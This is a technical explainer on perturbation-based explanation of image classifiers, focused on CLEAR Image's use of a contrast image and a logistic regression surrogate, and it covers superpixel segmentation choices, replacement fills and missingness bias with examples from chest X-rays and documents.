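# Explaining image classifiers by swapping regions with a contrast image and fitting a logistic regression

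## What these methods explain and how one explanation is made

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A classifier for chest X-rays may have only two classes, "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) and "healthy", and return 0.97 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Most image classifiers are neural networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines networks that pass a colour image through layers of filters and output a probability for each class. The filters are learned from labelled images, not written by hand, so a doctor who reads 0.97 cannot tell which part of the X-ray the number depends on.

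Perturbation methods are one family of techniques for finding out. The question they address is narrow: which regions of this one image produced this probability? To answer it, one replaces a part of the image, runs the classifier again and notes how far the probability moves. Suppose that replacing the lower left part of the lung takes "pleural effusion" from 0.97 down to 0.40, while replacing the shoulder leaves it at 0.97. The lung region then mattered to the classifier and the shoulder probably did not. (The "probably" allows for images in which two regions are each enough on their own, so that replacing either one changes nothing.)

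People want explanations for different reasons. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) examined a photograph of several sheep that a standard network had labelled "cow", and traced the label to the one black sheep. The network may have made this mistake because its training photographs contained few black sheep. In medicine the demand for explanations is strong but not universal. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) cites a panel of 37 experts who rated good performance as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only as recommended.

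An explanation describes the classifier, not the patient. Innani and colleagues distinguish between testing whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction and testing whether the explanation agrees with what specialists know about the disease. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. An explanation that marks the road is then correct, even if it looks odd to a person.

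Explanations based on regions can't capture some model behaviour. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mention a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent regions can account for the label.

### A black box, one image and one comparison

These methods treat the classifier as a black box, submitting images and reading off probabilities without access to its internals. Ribeiro and colleagues call such methods model-agnostic. Gradient-based methods, the main alternative, need the network's weights and activations. The black-box approach suits a hospital that wants to examine a vendor's product, since the vendor need not disclose anything. However, it takes more computing time, because each probability requires another run of the classifier. LIME, a well-known black-box method, usually uses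 about a thousand perturbed images per explanation, according to *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026).

The explanation is also local, meaning it holds for one image. A global explanation would describe the classifier's behaviour on every possible input. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, argue that this is impossible for many systems because the boundary between classes is too complicated. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a feature can matter a great deal across the whole dataset and very little in a given case, or the reverse. A ranking of regions for one patient's X-ray is therefore weak evidence of which regions matter in the next patient's. The regions themselves usually differ too, since the software draws them anew for each image.

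Each explanation is also limited to a particular contrast, which many perturbation methods leave unstated. A probability of 0.97 for "pleural effusion" needs an explanation relative to something else, such as a healthy chest or a chest with pneumonia, and the relevant regions may differ between the two. *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an old story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. The priest was asking why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than something else.

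In the question "why this class rather than that one?", "that one" is the contrast class. A contrast image is an image that lines up with the original and that the classifier puts in the contrast class. It supplies the replacement regions. White and colleagues build their method, CLEAR Image, around such an image.

### Probabilities, logits and four working terms

The classifier computes a probability p between 0 and 1. These methods are used to find which parts of the image affect p. They do not test whether p is accurate, for example whether 97 out of 100 X-rays with a score of 0.97 really show an effusion.

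For adding up the contributions of several regions, probabilities are awkward, because a sum can run past 1 or below 0. The logit avoids this. It is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

| Probability | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

A logit z can take any value, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that an X-ray with all its suspicious regions replaced has a logit of −4.6, and that restoring each of three regions adds 4.6. Restoring the first region raises the logit to 0 and the probability to 0.5. Restoring the second raises them to 4.6 and 0.99, and restoring the third raises them to 9.2 and 0.9999. The third region adds as much to the logit as each of the others, but it raises the probability by only about 0.01.

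These methods split an image into parts called regions. Other names for a region are segment, patch, superpixel (a group of adjoining pixels that look similar) and, for brain scans, region of interest. A perturbed image is a copy of the original with one or more regions replaced.

A surrogate is a simple equation that approximates the classifier near one image. It is fitted to the classifier's outputs on perturbed versions of that image. The classifier works on thousands of pixel values, but the surrogate is readable because it takes only one input per region, which is 1 if the region's original content is present and 0 if it is absent.

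An importance score is the number a method gives a region to measure its contribution to the output. Depending on the method, the score may be a drop in probability, an average probability, or, where the surrogate is a logistic regression, the region's coefficient, which is in logits. Scores from different methods can therefore be compared by rank but not by size. A score can be negative if the region's presence makes the class less likely.

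### One explanation in outline

Throughout their paper, White and colleagues use the example of a frontal chest X-ray that the classifier assigns to the class "pleural effusion" with high confidence. The contrast class is "healthy".

1. Make a healthy-looking counterpart. A generative network, trained to turn diseased X-rays into healthy ones, produces a version of the same chest with clear lungs. This is the contrast image, and the classifier has to put it in the class "healthy" for the rest to work.
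2. Split the X-ray into regions. The software uses the places where the two images differ as a first guide to the cuts, which is why the counterpart comes first. It then cuts the contrast image along the same lines, so that each region of the diseased X-ray has a healthy twin of the same shape in the same position.
3. Swap regions in combinations. The software replaces one region with its twin, then a different one, then pairs, and so on up to four at a time. Each result is a perturbed image, partly the patient's own X-ray and partly the healthy version.
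4. Record the probabilities. The classifier runs on every perturbed image, and the software stores the probability of "pleural effusion" each time.
5. Fit a logistic regression. Every perturbed image becomes one row of a table, with a 1 for each region that still has its original content, a 0 for each region taken from the contrast image, and the recorded probability at the end. White and colleagues give the case of four regions with the first one swapped and a probability of 0.75, which makes the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0.75. The regression looks for one coefficient per region such that the coefficients of the regions present, plus a constant, reproduce the recorded probabilities as closely as possible after conversion from logits.
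6. Rank the regions by coefficient. The region with the largest positive coefficient did most to push the X-ray towards "pleural effusion" and away from "healthy".

A radiologist can then check where the top regions lie. In an upright patient, the fluid sinks to the bottom of the chest cavity and shows up as a white area, so high scores there would agree with ordinary practice. A high score for a region near the collarbone, or for one that contains medical equipment, would be a reason to distrust the classifier, provided that the ranking is right. The ranking may be wrong because the surrogate only approximates the classifier and is fitted to composite images rather than real X-rays.

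Besides ranking the regions, CLEAR Image reports the regression equation and any region that is sufficient by itself for a high probability. It also lists counterfactual images, which are perturbed images that the classifier puts in the other class but would return to the original class if any one of the swapped regions were restored. For these images it reports fidelity errors, the differences between the probabilities that the equation predicts and the ones that the classifier returns.

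### From a grey square to a contrast image

Three older methods for images form the background to CLEAR Image. Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) moves a grey square across the image and records the probability of the correct class at each position. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations; Ribeiro et al., 2016) greys out random sets of regions and fits a linear equation to the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to perturbed images closer to the original. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk et al., 2018) darkens random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the average probability over the masked images in which that pixel remained visible.

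*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which model output they study, and how they condense the results into a measure of influence. Occlusion, LIME and RISE all study the prediction for a single image, so they differ only in how they remove content and how they summarise the results. CLEAR Image came after that survey but fits the same scheme well. It also studies the prediction for a single image, but makes new choices for the other two steps, replacing regions with those from a contrast image and summarising the results with a logistic regression.

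The first version of CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations viA Regression), which White and d'Avila Garcez presented in 2020 after a preprint the year before, works on tables of data such as loan applications rather than on images. In their example, a bank's model refuses Mr Jones a loan on a salary of $32,000 but would accept him on $35,000. Stating that threshold is a counterfactual explanation in the sense then common in the field. White and d'Avila Garcez found it incomplete because it leaves out how much each feature contributed to the score and how the features interact. LIME supplies an equation with such contributions, but in their view it lacks counterfactuals and a measure of how closely its equation follows the model. CLEAR combines the two approaches by searching for the smallest changes that flip the decision, fitting a regression around the input, and checking the regression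 against those changes.

The standard behind this comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who held that an explanation must show both what an event depends on and how. There is a good argument for giving an equation as well as examples to someone who wants to know how a classifier behaves around one case, though someone who only wants the loan may be content with the $35,000 figure.

The image version of CLEAR appeared as a preprint in June 2021. In *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) replaced LIME's grey patches with regions from a generated contrast image. A counterfactual for numerical data gives the smallest change to a value, such as a $3,000 higher salary, whereas one for images gives the smallest set of regions that must be swapped to change the classification. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021)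 lists among CLEAR's main differences from LIME that it finds actual counterfactuals and includes them in its regression. In the 2023 journal version, White and colleagues name brain imaging as the next application, since researchers already align brain scans to a common template and could take the contrast image from a real person in the other class, without a generative network.

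## Splitting the image into regions

The X-rays that White and colleagues used measure 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 pixels each. A surrogate with one coefficient per pixel would need at least that many runs of the classifier. Most of those runs would provide little information, since changing a single pixel seldom moves the probability noticeably. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) gives this amount of computation as the reason perturbation methods usually score larger segments. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* that nobody can tell from a single pixel what it shows or where in the picture it came from.

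When pixels are grouped into regions, all the pixels in a region share one score. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) states the underlying assumption that every pixel in the group has the same effect on the output. Suppose the lower half of a region shows fluid and the upper half shows a rib. Swapping the region for its healthy version lowers the probability of "pleural effusion", so the region gets a high score, but the reader can't tell from the score whether the fluid or the rib was responsible. The opposite error can occur when a border splits the fluid in half. If either half is enough for the classifier, both regions can look unimportant. Sokol and Flach (2020) make the more general point in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that the choice of regions defines the question the explanation answers.

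In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much a poor split can hide. They trained a classifier on scanned documents such as invoices, forms and letters, many of which carry an identification code that gives the category away. Earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on these codes as a shortcut. The team used LIME to explain the same 60 classifications twice, once with regions drawn around blocks of text and once with SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups similar pixels. With text blocks, the code was the most important region in 15 documents. With SLIC, it reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. The sample is small because they had to check the explanations by hand. An analyst who saw only the SLIC explanations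 would probably have missed the shortcut.

### Grids, windows and maps drawn in advance

The simplest split cuts the image into equal squares regardless of its content. Zeiler and Fergus instead slide a grey square across the image, which requires no split. Both methods take little compute and use the same layout for every image, but they depend on the size of the square. A large square mixes fluid with rib, while a small one may cover too little of the fluid to change the output. In a case study on breast mammograms, Rafferty et al. note that cancers can be extremely small, which causes problems for many techniques because they rely on segmentation.

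Specialists can draw the regions once and reuse them when all images share a layout. For brain scans aligned to a common template, White and colleagues suggest taking the regions from a brain atlas, a map that divides the template into neurologically meaningful areas. Each region then corresponds to the same part of the brain in every patient. The later study of stroke patients uses an atlas of 116 areas. However, strokes do not follow the atlas's borders, so a lesion may fill only one corner of an area. The score of that area then covers both damaged and healthy tissue.

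Experts can also draw regions for each image. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that this works better than automatic splitting when the relevant feature is noisy or partly covered, though it takes an expert's time for every image. *XAI-CLIP* (Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that links images with text to locate the relevant organ, then perturbs only that part of the scan. This cut the run time by up to 60 per cent and raised the overlap score of occlusion explanations by 96.7 per cent compared with conventional perturbation. The method explains programs that outline organs, not classifiers. If it were applied to a classifier, it could not reveal reliance on anything outside the organ, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the image.

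### Grouping similar pixels

For photographs, most methods in the LIME family let an algorithm form superpixels. Schallner and colleagues describe four:

- Quickshift, the default in LIME, links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser part of the space of colours and positions. Pixels whose links lead to the same peak form a region. The user has no direct control over the number or size of the regions.
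- SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearby centre that it matches best in colour and position. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats until the centres settle.
- Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region and joins neighbours, so that differences stay small inside a region and large across its borders. The resulting regions vary widely in size and shape.
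- Compact watershed treats the edges in the image as ridges in a landscape, floods the landscape from a set of starting points and puts borders where the waters meet. A penalty on distance keeps the regions compact.

In SLIC, the distance between a pixel and a centre combines the colour difference d_c with the spatial distance d_s:

D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² · m² )

Here S is the initial spacing of the centres, and m sets how much position counts relative to colour. With 64 centres on a 256 by 256 image, S is 32 pixels. A high m gives compact, almost square regions, while a low m gives regions that follow the colours more closely.

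None of the four algorithms uses the classifier. According to *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, such algorithms work without labels, so their regions are statistically independent of the network's training objective. The classifier's output therefore can't influence the shape of the regions used to explain it. The regions also can't follow semantic boundaries that don't coincide with changes in colour. According to *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (2025), SLIC often merges an object with its background, divides large objects, and can't adapt the number of regions to the complexity of the scene.

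Small errors at a region's border matter too. Lindl and colleagues replaced regions with content from an image-filling network and found that quickshift tends to leave thin remnants of an object outside the region. In a photograph of three rose hips, the network rebuilt the fruit from those remnants until the region was widened. In other photographs, replacing the original region barely lowered the classifier's confidence, but adding a margin of 8 pixels caused a large drop.

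The choice of algorithm clearly affects the scores. Schallner and colleagues trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells and ran LIME on 85 infected cells, each with one visible parasite. They compared the top-ranked region with the area a person had marked, using the Jaccard coefficient (the shared area divided by the combined area, so 1 is a perfect match). Default quickshift scored 0.52, tuned quickshift 0.89, Felzenszwalb 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and compact watershed 0.98. Much of the gap comes from tuning, since the researchers tuned each algorithm using this same measure, which raised quickshift's score by 0.37. The scores also measure agreement with a person. They would be just as high if the classifier had recognised the cells by something else and LIME had missed it, so they are better evidence of which algorithm outlines a parasite well than of which one explains the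 network. Schallner and colleagues expect compact watershed to do worse where the relevant features are large and uneven.

### What the split does to stability and fit

Telnoff and colleagues ran a broader comparison on three easily confused document types: invoices, budgets and forms. They changed only the split, keeping the classifier and LIME's settings fixed. In the table, agreement between runs is the average rank correlation between explanations of the same image from different random perturbations, where 1 means the same ranking every time. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces. Insertion is the average probability as regions are restored to a fully masked page, from most to least important. Deletion is the average as regions are masked in the same order, starting from the full page, so lower is better.

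| Split | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text blocks only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text blocks, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text blocks, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

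Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should follow the structure of the document, but their results only partly support this. The most stable split is the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the content, probably because it has only 16 regions. Each extra region adds a coefficient to estimate from the same number of perturbed images, and the researchers found that agreement falls as the number of regions grows and rises with the number of perturbed images. Text blocks do best on insertion and deletion, but that lead depends on how the rest of the page is treated, since adding it as a single region cuts the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. Even the best surrogate leaves more than 40 per cent of the variation unexplained.

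How well a filling hides a region also depends on the region's size. Sokol and Flach split 100 photographs into 5 to 40 regions with SLIC and covered growing numbers of them with different colours. Painting each region in its own average colour, LIME's default, hid less from the classifier than any other choice, and the gap widened as the regions shrank. A small region tends to be nearly uniform, so its average colour looks much like the original. Comparing two splits with this filling therefore partly compares how well it works at each region size.

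### Regions from a segmentation model

Newer methods take the regions from a network trained to outline objects. The best-known such network is Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. Given a point in an image, SAM outlines whatever is there. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) presents DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME that uses SAM. The software prompts SAM with a 32 × 32 grid of points and collects the outlines.

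According to *Superpixel Segmentation* (2024), those outlines often overlap and leave some pixels in no region. DSEG-LIME first drops outlines of fewer than 500 pixels. It then arranges the rest in a tree by how much of one outline lies inside another, so a shirt goes below the person wearing it. The explanation uses only the top level of the tree, and any leftover pixels join the nearest region. Users can request a second round, which splits the highest-scoring regions into their parts, for example a car into doors and windscreen. *Superpixel Segmentation* instead cuts small objects out of the larger ones they overlap, so the two methods can produce different regions from the same outlines.

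Knab and colleagues compared SAM with older segmentation algorithms on 100 photographs, tuning the older ones to give about as many regions as SAM (21 on average). They removed the top-ranked regions, up to three per image, to check whether those regions mattered to the classification. Plain LIME passed this deletion check in 72 cases with SAM, against 39 with SLIC, 33 with quickshift, 43 with Felzenszwalb and 44 with watershed. When they kept only the top regions, SAM no longer led. The class stayed the same in 77 cases with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with watershed. SAM's explanations covered slightly more of the image, and the run took about 1.8 times as long as with SLIC. In a gradual deletion test, plain LIME did worse with SAM than with SLIC (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better), but three variants of LIME did clearly better with SAM.

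The user study favoured SAM more strongly. The 87 participants rated its explanations 4.16 out of 5 on average, while Felzenszwalb came second with 3.25 and quickshift last with 1.99. People naturally prefer seeing a whole guitar to seeing a ragged patch of one. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can feel intuitive without reflecting how the model works. If the regions are whole objects, the explanation can never show that a classifier used only the guitar's strings.

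They also warn that SAM may do no better than the older algorithms where finding the right regions takes expert knowledge. Fluid in a chest X-ray could be such a case, since it is a cloudy area rather than an object with an outline. MedSAM, a version adapted to medical images, was trained on about 1.57 million pairs of images and outlines. But according to Alzubaidi and colleagues, it relies on a box drawn around the target, so someone has to locate the target first.

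### How CLEAR Image draws its regions

CLEAR Image starts from the contrast image when it divides an image into regions, then uses the classifier to help set their size. White and colleagues call this the GAN-augmented segmentation algorithm, after the generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces the contrast image. The steps below combine the pseudocode in the 2021 preprint with the text of the journal version.

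1. Subtract. The software compares the two images pixel by pixel. The result, the difference mask, is bright where the healthy version departs strongly from the original and dark where the two agree.
2. Set two thresholds. Otsu's method looks at the spread of values in an image and puts a cut where the values on each side are as alike as possible. Multi-Otsu does the same with several cuts. If most differences lie near 0, some near 40 and a few near 130, it would put a low threshold between the first two groups and a high one between the last two. The user can also set both thresholds by hand.
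3. Take regions from the large differences. Patches of pixels above the high threshold become the first set of regions. If there are fewer than two, the software lowers the threshold until there are.
4. Find more regions where the differences are small. The low threshold marks out these areas. Connected component labelling then gives each island of touching pixels its own number, and erosion peels a thin layer off the edges, which removes specks and breaks narrow bridges between islands. Felzenszwalb's algorithm cuts what remains into regions by the texture and brightness of the original X-ray alone.
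5. Test each region on the classifier. The software swaps one region at a time for its healthy twin. If any single swap changes the class to "healthy", the split is finished.
6. Otherwise enlarge and repeat. Felzenszwalb's algorithm has a setting for the minimum region size, which begins at 250 pixels, about the area of a 16 by 16 square. The software raises it by 25 pixels per round, and the regions from step 4 grow by merging with their neighbours. The loop ends when a single region flips the class or when the number of regions leaves the limits that the user has set.
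7. Cut the contrast image along the same borders.

Steps 4 to 6 are optional. White and colleagues left them out for artificial images of simple shapes, where the large differences alone gave a good split.

The method adds a second set of regions because the difference mask alone can include regions that don't matter to the classifier and omit ones that do. In one X-ray, the mask consisted of four regions. Swapping them showed that the two nearest the top were irrelevant to the classification, and that one of the other two was far more important than the other. The mask records how much the brightness changed, but the classifier may not respond to a large change in one place and may be sensitive to a faint one elsewhere. The mask can therefore miss important areas that differ only faintly between the two images.

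White and colleagues write that the mask "will often miss" such areas but do not say how often. Their later test on annotated images compares the full algorithm with plain Felzenszwalb but does not test the difference mask alone, so the argument against using only the mask rests mainly on examples and the reasoning above. That reasoning is sound, and the second set of regions can do little harm, because swapping an irrelevant region won't change the probability and its coefficient should be near zero.

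### Where the split depends on the result

The enlargement loop is harder to defend because it searches for a split in which one region alone flips the class, and a large enough region will always do so. A region covering the whole X-ray, for example, would turn it into the contrast image, which is healthy by construction. When a report lists a region that flips the diagnosis by itself, the search may have enlarged the region until it did. Superpixels from SLIC or quickshift avoid this problem because those algorithms never run the classifier.

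The search still has a reasonable purpose, because regions too small to change anything make a useless explanation, and fewer regions make the regression easier to fit, as the document experiments suggest. But it often ends without finding a region whose swap is enough on its own. In the chest X-ray experiment, a single swap was enough in only 17 per cent of images and the others needed two or more, so the limits on the number of regions must have ended the search in most cases. The search still biases the split towards larger regions, which are more likely to mix fluid with healthy tissue. It can also affect whether an image counts as overdetermined, because merging two sufficient regions leaves only one, and enlarging an insufficient region can make it sufficient.

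White and colleagues name a different weakness as a key limitation of the method, which is that the contrast image both guides the split and supplies the replacements. An unneeded change in that image does less harm than a missing one. If the generator needlessly changes the shape of a rib, the rib becomes a region, but swapping it leaves the probability unchanged, so it correctly gets a low score. If the generator fails to remove a patch of fluid, the difference there is small, so the patch does not become one of the first regions. Step 4 may still pick it up, but the contrast image also contains fluid there, so the swap changes nothing and the patch wrongly gets a low score. The fidelity errors won't reveal this, because they compare the equation with the classifier on composites of the same two images.

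White and colleagues paste the generated content only into the lung area, which they regard as an advantage because it keeps the explanation on the relevant part of the X-ray. Outside the lungs, the original and its contrast image are identical apart from some blending at the edges, so if the classifier relied on a marker near the shoulder, swapping that region would have no effect and the marker would score close to zero.

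A user can test for some of these problems by repeating the explanation with another split. The software lets the user replace the thresholding method or the Felzenszwalb step, or use one of LIME's algorithms throughout. SLIC regions don't depend on the contrast image or the classifier, so if the same part of the lung still ranks highest with them, the ranking doesn't depend on the enlargement loop. The user would still miss a patch of fluid that the generator left in place, and would need a second contrast image from a different source to find it.

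## What takes a region's place

The split determines which pixels change together, but what replaces them is a separate choice. Most image classifiers need a complete grid of pixels, so a method can't leave a region empty, and the replacement determines what a drop in probability means. In the X-ray example, replacing part of the lung lowered the probability of "pleural effusion" from 0.97 to 0.40. If the replacement is clear lung, the drop compares fluid with clear lung, but if it is a black patch, the comparison is with something no ordinary X-ray has in that place.

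| Replacement | Likely result in the fluid region | Question that the change in probability answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | A black or grey patch | How does the output change when this colour covers the region? |
| Blur | A slightly softer white haze | How much does the output depend on fine detail in the region? |
| Inpainting | Whatever the surroundings suggest, possibly more fluid | How would the output change if the region simply continued its surroundings? |
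| Region from a contrast image | Clear lung | How would the output change if the region looked as it does in the contrast class? |

### Flat colours and blur

Black, grey and white patches take almost no compute, since they need no second model. Black became popular because people reasoned that pixel values near zero have little effect on a simple model. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the choice arbitrary, because real networks add constants to their inputs and receive images in which only some pixels are black.

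Grey usually means the average colour of the training photographs. For ImageNet, a photograph collection used to train many standard classifiers, that is (124, 116, 104) on a scale from 0 to 255. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which chooses among several fills, treats this grey as the neutral option. It adds white for things that are nearly black, since painting those black would change little.

A flat colour has a real meaning in some kinds of image. In a wafer map, which shows the state of each chip on a disc of silicon, zero marks the area outside the disc, so *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) treats setting pixels to zero as the natural way to remove evidence. But Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal satellite image.

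Blur removes fine detail and keeps rough shapes and colours, so it is useful for testing whether a classifier relies on texture. It works badly for the X-ray because a pool of fluid is mostly a smooth white area, and a low score might only mean that the blur removed nothing.

### Filling in from the surroundings

Inpainting uses a second network to fill the gap with content that fits the rest of the image. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used it to change the question behind the explanation. Earlier methods looked for the region whose replacement by an uninformative value, such as a blur, changes the output most. Chang and colleagues wanted the region whose replacement by plausible alternative content does so. Their target is the probability of class c when the classifier has no information about the region:

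P(c | rest of image) = average of P(c | rest of image, filling) over plausible fillings

A generative network supplies the fillings, and likely ones turn up more often than unlikely ones. The method, called FIDO, draws random masks and builds a composite from each:

composite = z · original + (1 − z) · filling

Here z is 1 for a pixel that stays and 0 for a pixel that the network fills. FIDO adjusts each pixel's chance of staying until it finds a small set of original pixels that preserves the classification. It uses gradients to do this, so it needs access to the classifier's internals.

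Chang and colleagues compared ways to fill a replaced region on 1,971 photographs, measuring how much of the highlighted area fell outside a box around the labelled object. Filling with a strong inpainting network left less outside the box than filling with average grey, blur or random colour. This result favours inpainting as long as the classifier relies on the object, but a correct explanation of a classifier that relied on the background would score badly on this measure.

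Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, put an inpainting network called DeepFill into three existing methods, including occlusion and LIME. The LIME version is known as LIME-G. They found that DeepFill does well when it replaces an object with background, but pastes feathers and beaks into the scene when it has to fill in the background around a bird. LIME removes random sets of regions, so it will often need both kinds of filling in one image.

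### Regions from an image of another class

Shih, Tien and Karnin presented GANMEX, a forerunner of CLEAR Image, in 2020. According to White and colleagues, GANMEX modified the training of StarGAN, a network that translates images from one class to another, and used the resulting images in place of the uniform or blurred ones used in earlier work.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes real photographs of two bird species and looks for a region of the second photograph that pushes the classifier towards the second species when it replaces a region of the first. The method swaps the regions in the network's internal feature maps, and they can lie in different places, so the photographs need not line up. CLEAR Image swaps pixels, which works for a black-box classifier but requires an aligned pair.

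### Why this class rather than that one

The argument for contrast images starts from what people want to know when they ask why something happened. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held in 1980 that "why E?" implicitly means "why E rather than F?", where F comes from a set of alternatives that did not happen. Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in 2018 and concluded that people seek explanations in response to particular cases that did not occur. Drawing on both, White and colleagues object that LIME, FIDO and similar methods compare an image with uninformative content, so their scores do not explain why E happened rather than F.

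The benefit of a contrast image is clearest when a classifier has many classes. Covering a zebra's stripes in grey lowers the probability of "zebra", but the lost probability could go to "horse", "crossword puzzle" or any other class. Chang and colleagues got more artefacts when they searched for the smallest damaging deletion than when they searched for the smallest sufficient region. They suspected that this was because there are many ways to raise the probability of some class among the other 999. Using a horse-like version of the same animal as the contrast image limits the comparison to zebra and horse. For "why a zebra and not a horse?", White and colleagues expect the stripes to stand out. For "why a zebra and not a tiger?", the shape of the head would probably matter more.

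A contrast image helps less when there are only two classes. If a chest X-ray can only be classified as "pleural effusion" or "healthy", the alternative to each class is already fixed, so the main benefit of the contrast image is realistic content in the swapped regions.

The philosophical argument does not by itself require a contrast image, because a user could get a contrastive answer from any filling by tracking the difference between two classes' logits. CLEAR Image also uses only one contrast image per explanation, while the formula of Chang and colleagues averages over many fillings. The scores are therefore relative to one particular healthy version of this chest, and a second generator might produce a different ranking. Whether contrastive explanations help radiologists is an empirical question, and White and colleagues leave the user study to future work.

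### Fillings unlike anything in the training data

A classifier's output is dependable only on images that resemble its training images. A photograph with black squares over a third of its area does not resemble them, so a drop in probability may come from the squares rather than from the loss of what they cover. Jain and colleagues named this effect missingness bias. They compared a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so the researchers could leave patches out instead of painting over them.

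One study blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches step by step in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", presumably because a pattern of black squares looks like them. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. They changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. A transformer usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

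The bias carried over to LIME. Jain and colleagues explained the same classifications with eight fill colours and compared the top regions for each pair of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. The researchers then removed the top-ranked regions and measured how soon the predicted class changed. LIME's explanation for the ResNet did no better than an explanation made for a different network or a random ranking. But this test also blacks out regions, so it has the same bias and could not separate good explanations from bad ones. The result therefore doesn't prove that all of those explanations were wrong.

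Filling regions with the average colour or random colours gave much the same result as filling them with black. Training the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out reduced the bias, but the explanation then applies to the retrained network rather than the one in use.

Later work has found similar effects outside ordinary photographs. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out part of a satellite image of farmland, the classifier's probability for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99, so occlusion would have given the covered fields a negative score. For microscope slides of tissue, Innani and colleagues warn that solid patches produce artefacts that do not look like tissue and distort the scores.

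Agarwal and Nguyen describe a photograph of a freight car to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.832 for the right class. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the probability to 0.391, but greying out much of the background while leaving the car in place lowered it to 0.003. Taken literally, these results would mean that the background matters more than the car. Inpainting the background instead of greying it out caused a smaller drop.

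Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the problem in a medical setting. Their vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumour", but the label changed to "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. So a transformer can still have this bias if the method paints patches black instead of dropping them. In a chest X-ray, this bias would give positive scores to regions unrelated to the fluid, because covering any of them would push the output towards "healthy".

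Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier alone and corrects its output. It takes the vector of logits z and computes

corrected logits = W · z + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. A fitting procedure chooses both so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the classifier's original answer for the complete image. The bias grows with the share of the image that is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the network's architecture did, and explanations from LIME improved on the brain scans. Filling the gaps with the average pixel colour gave inconsistent results.

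The method fits the correction to the original answer even for masked images that lack the tumour, where the answer should change. The correction could therefore hide some real importance along with the bias. A linear correction of the output can do little of this selectively, but the user is still explaining a slightly different classifier.

### Fillings too much like the original

The opposite error is easier to miss because the images look fine. If the replacement carries the same information as the region, the probability barely changes and the region gets a low score. White and colleagues identify blur and uninformative inpainting as the likely causes.

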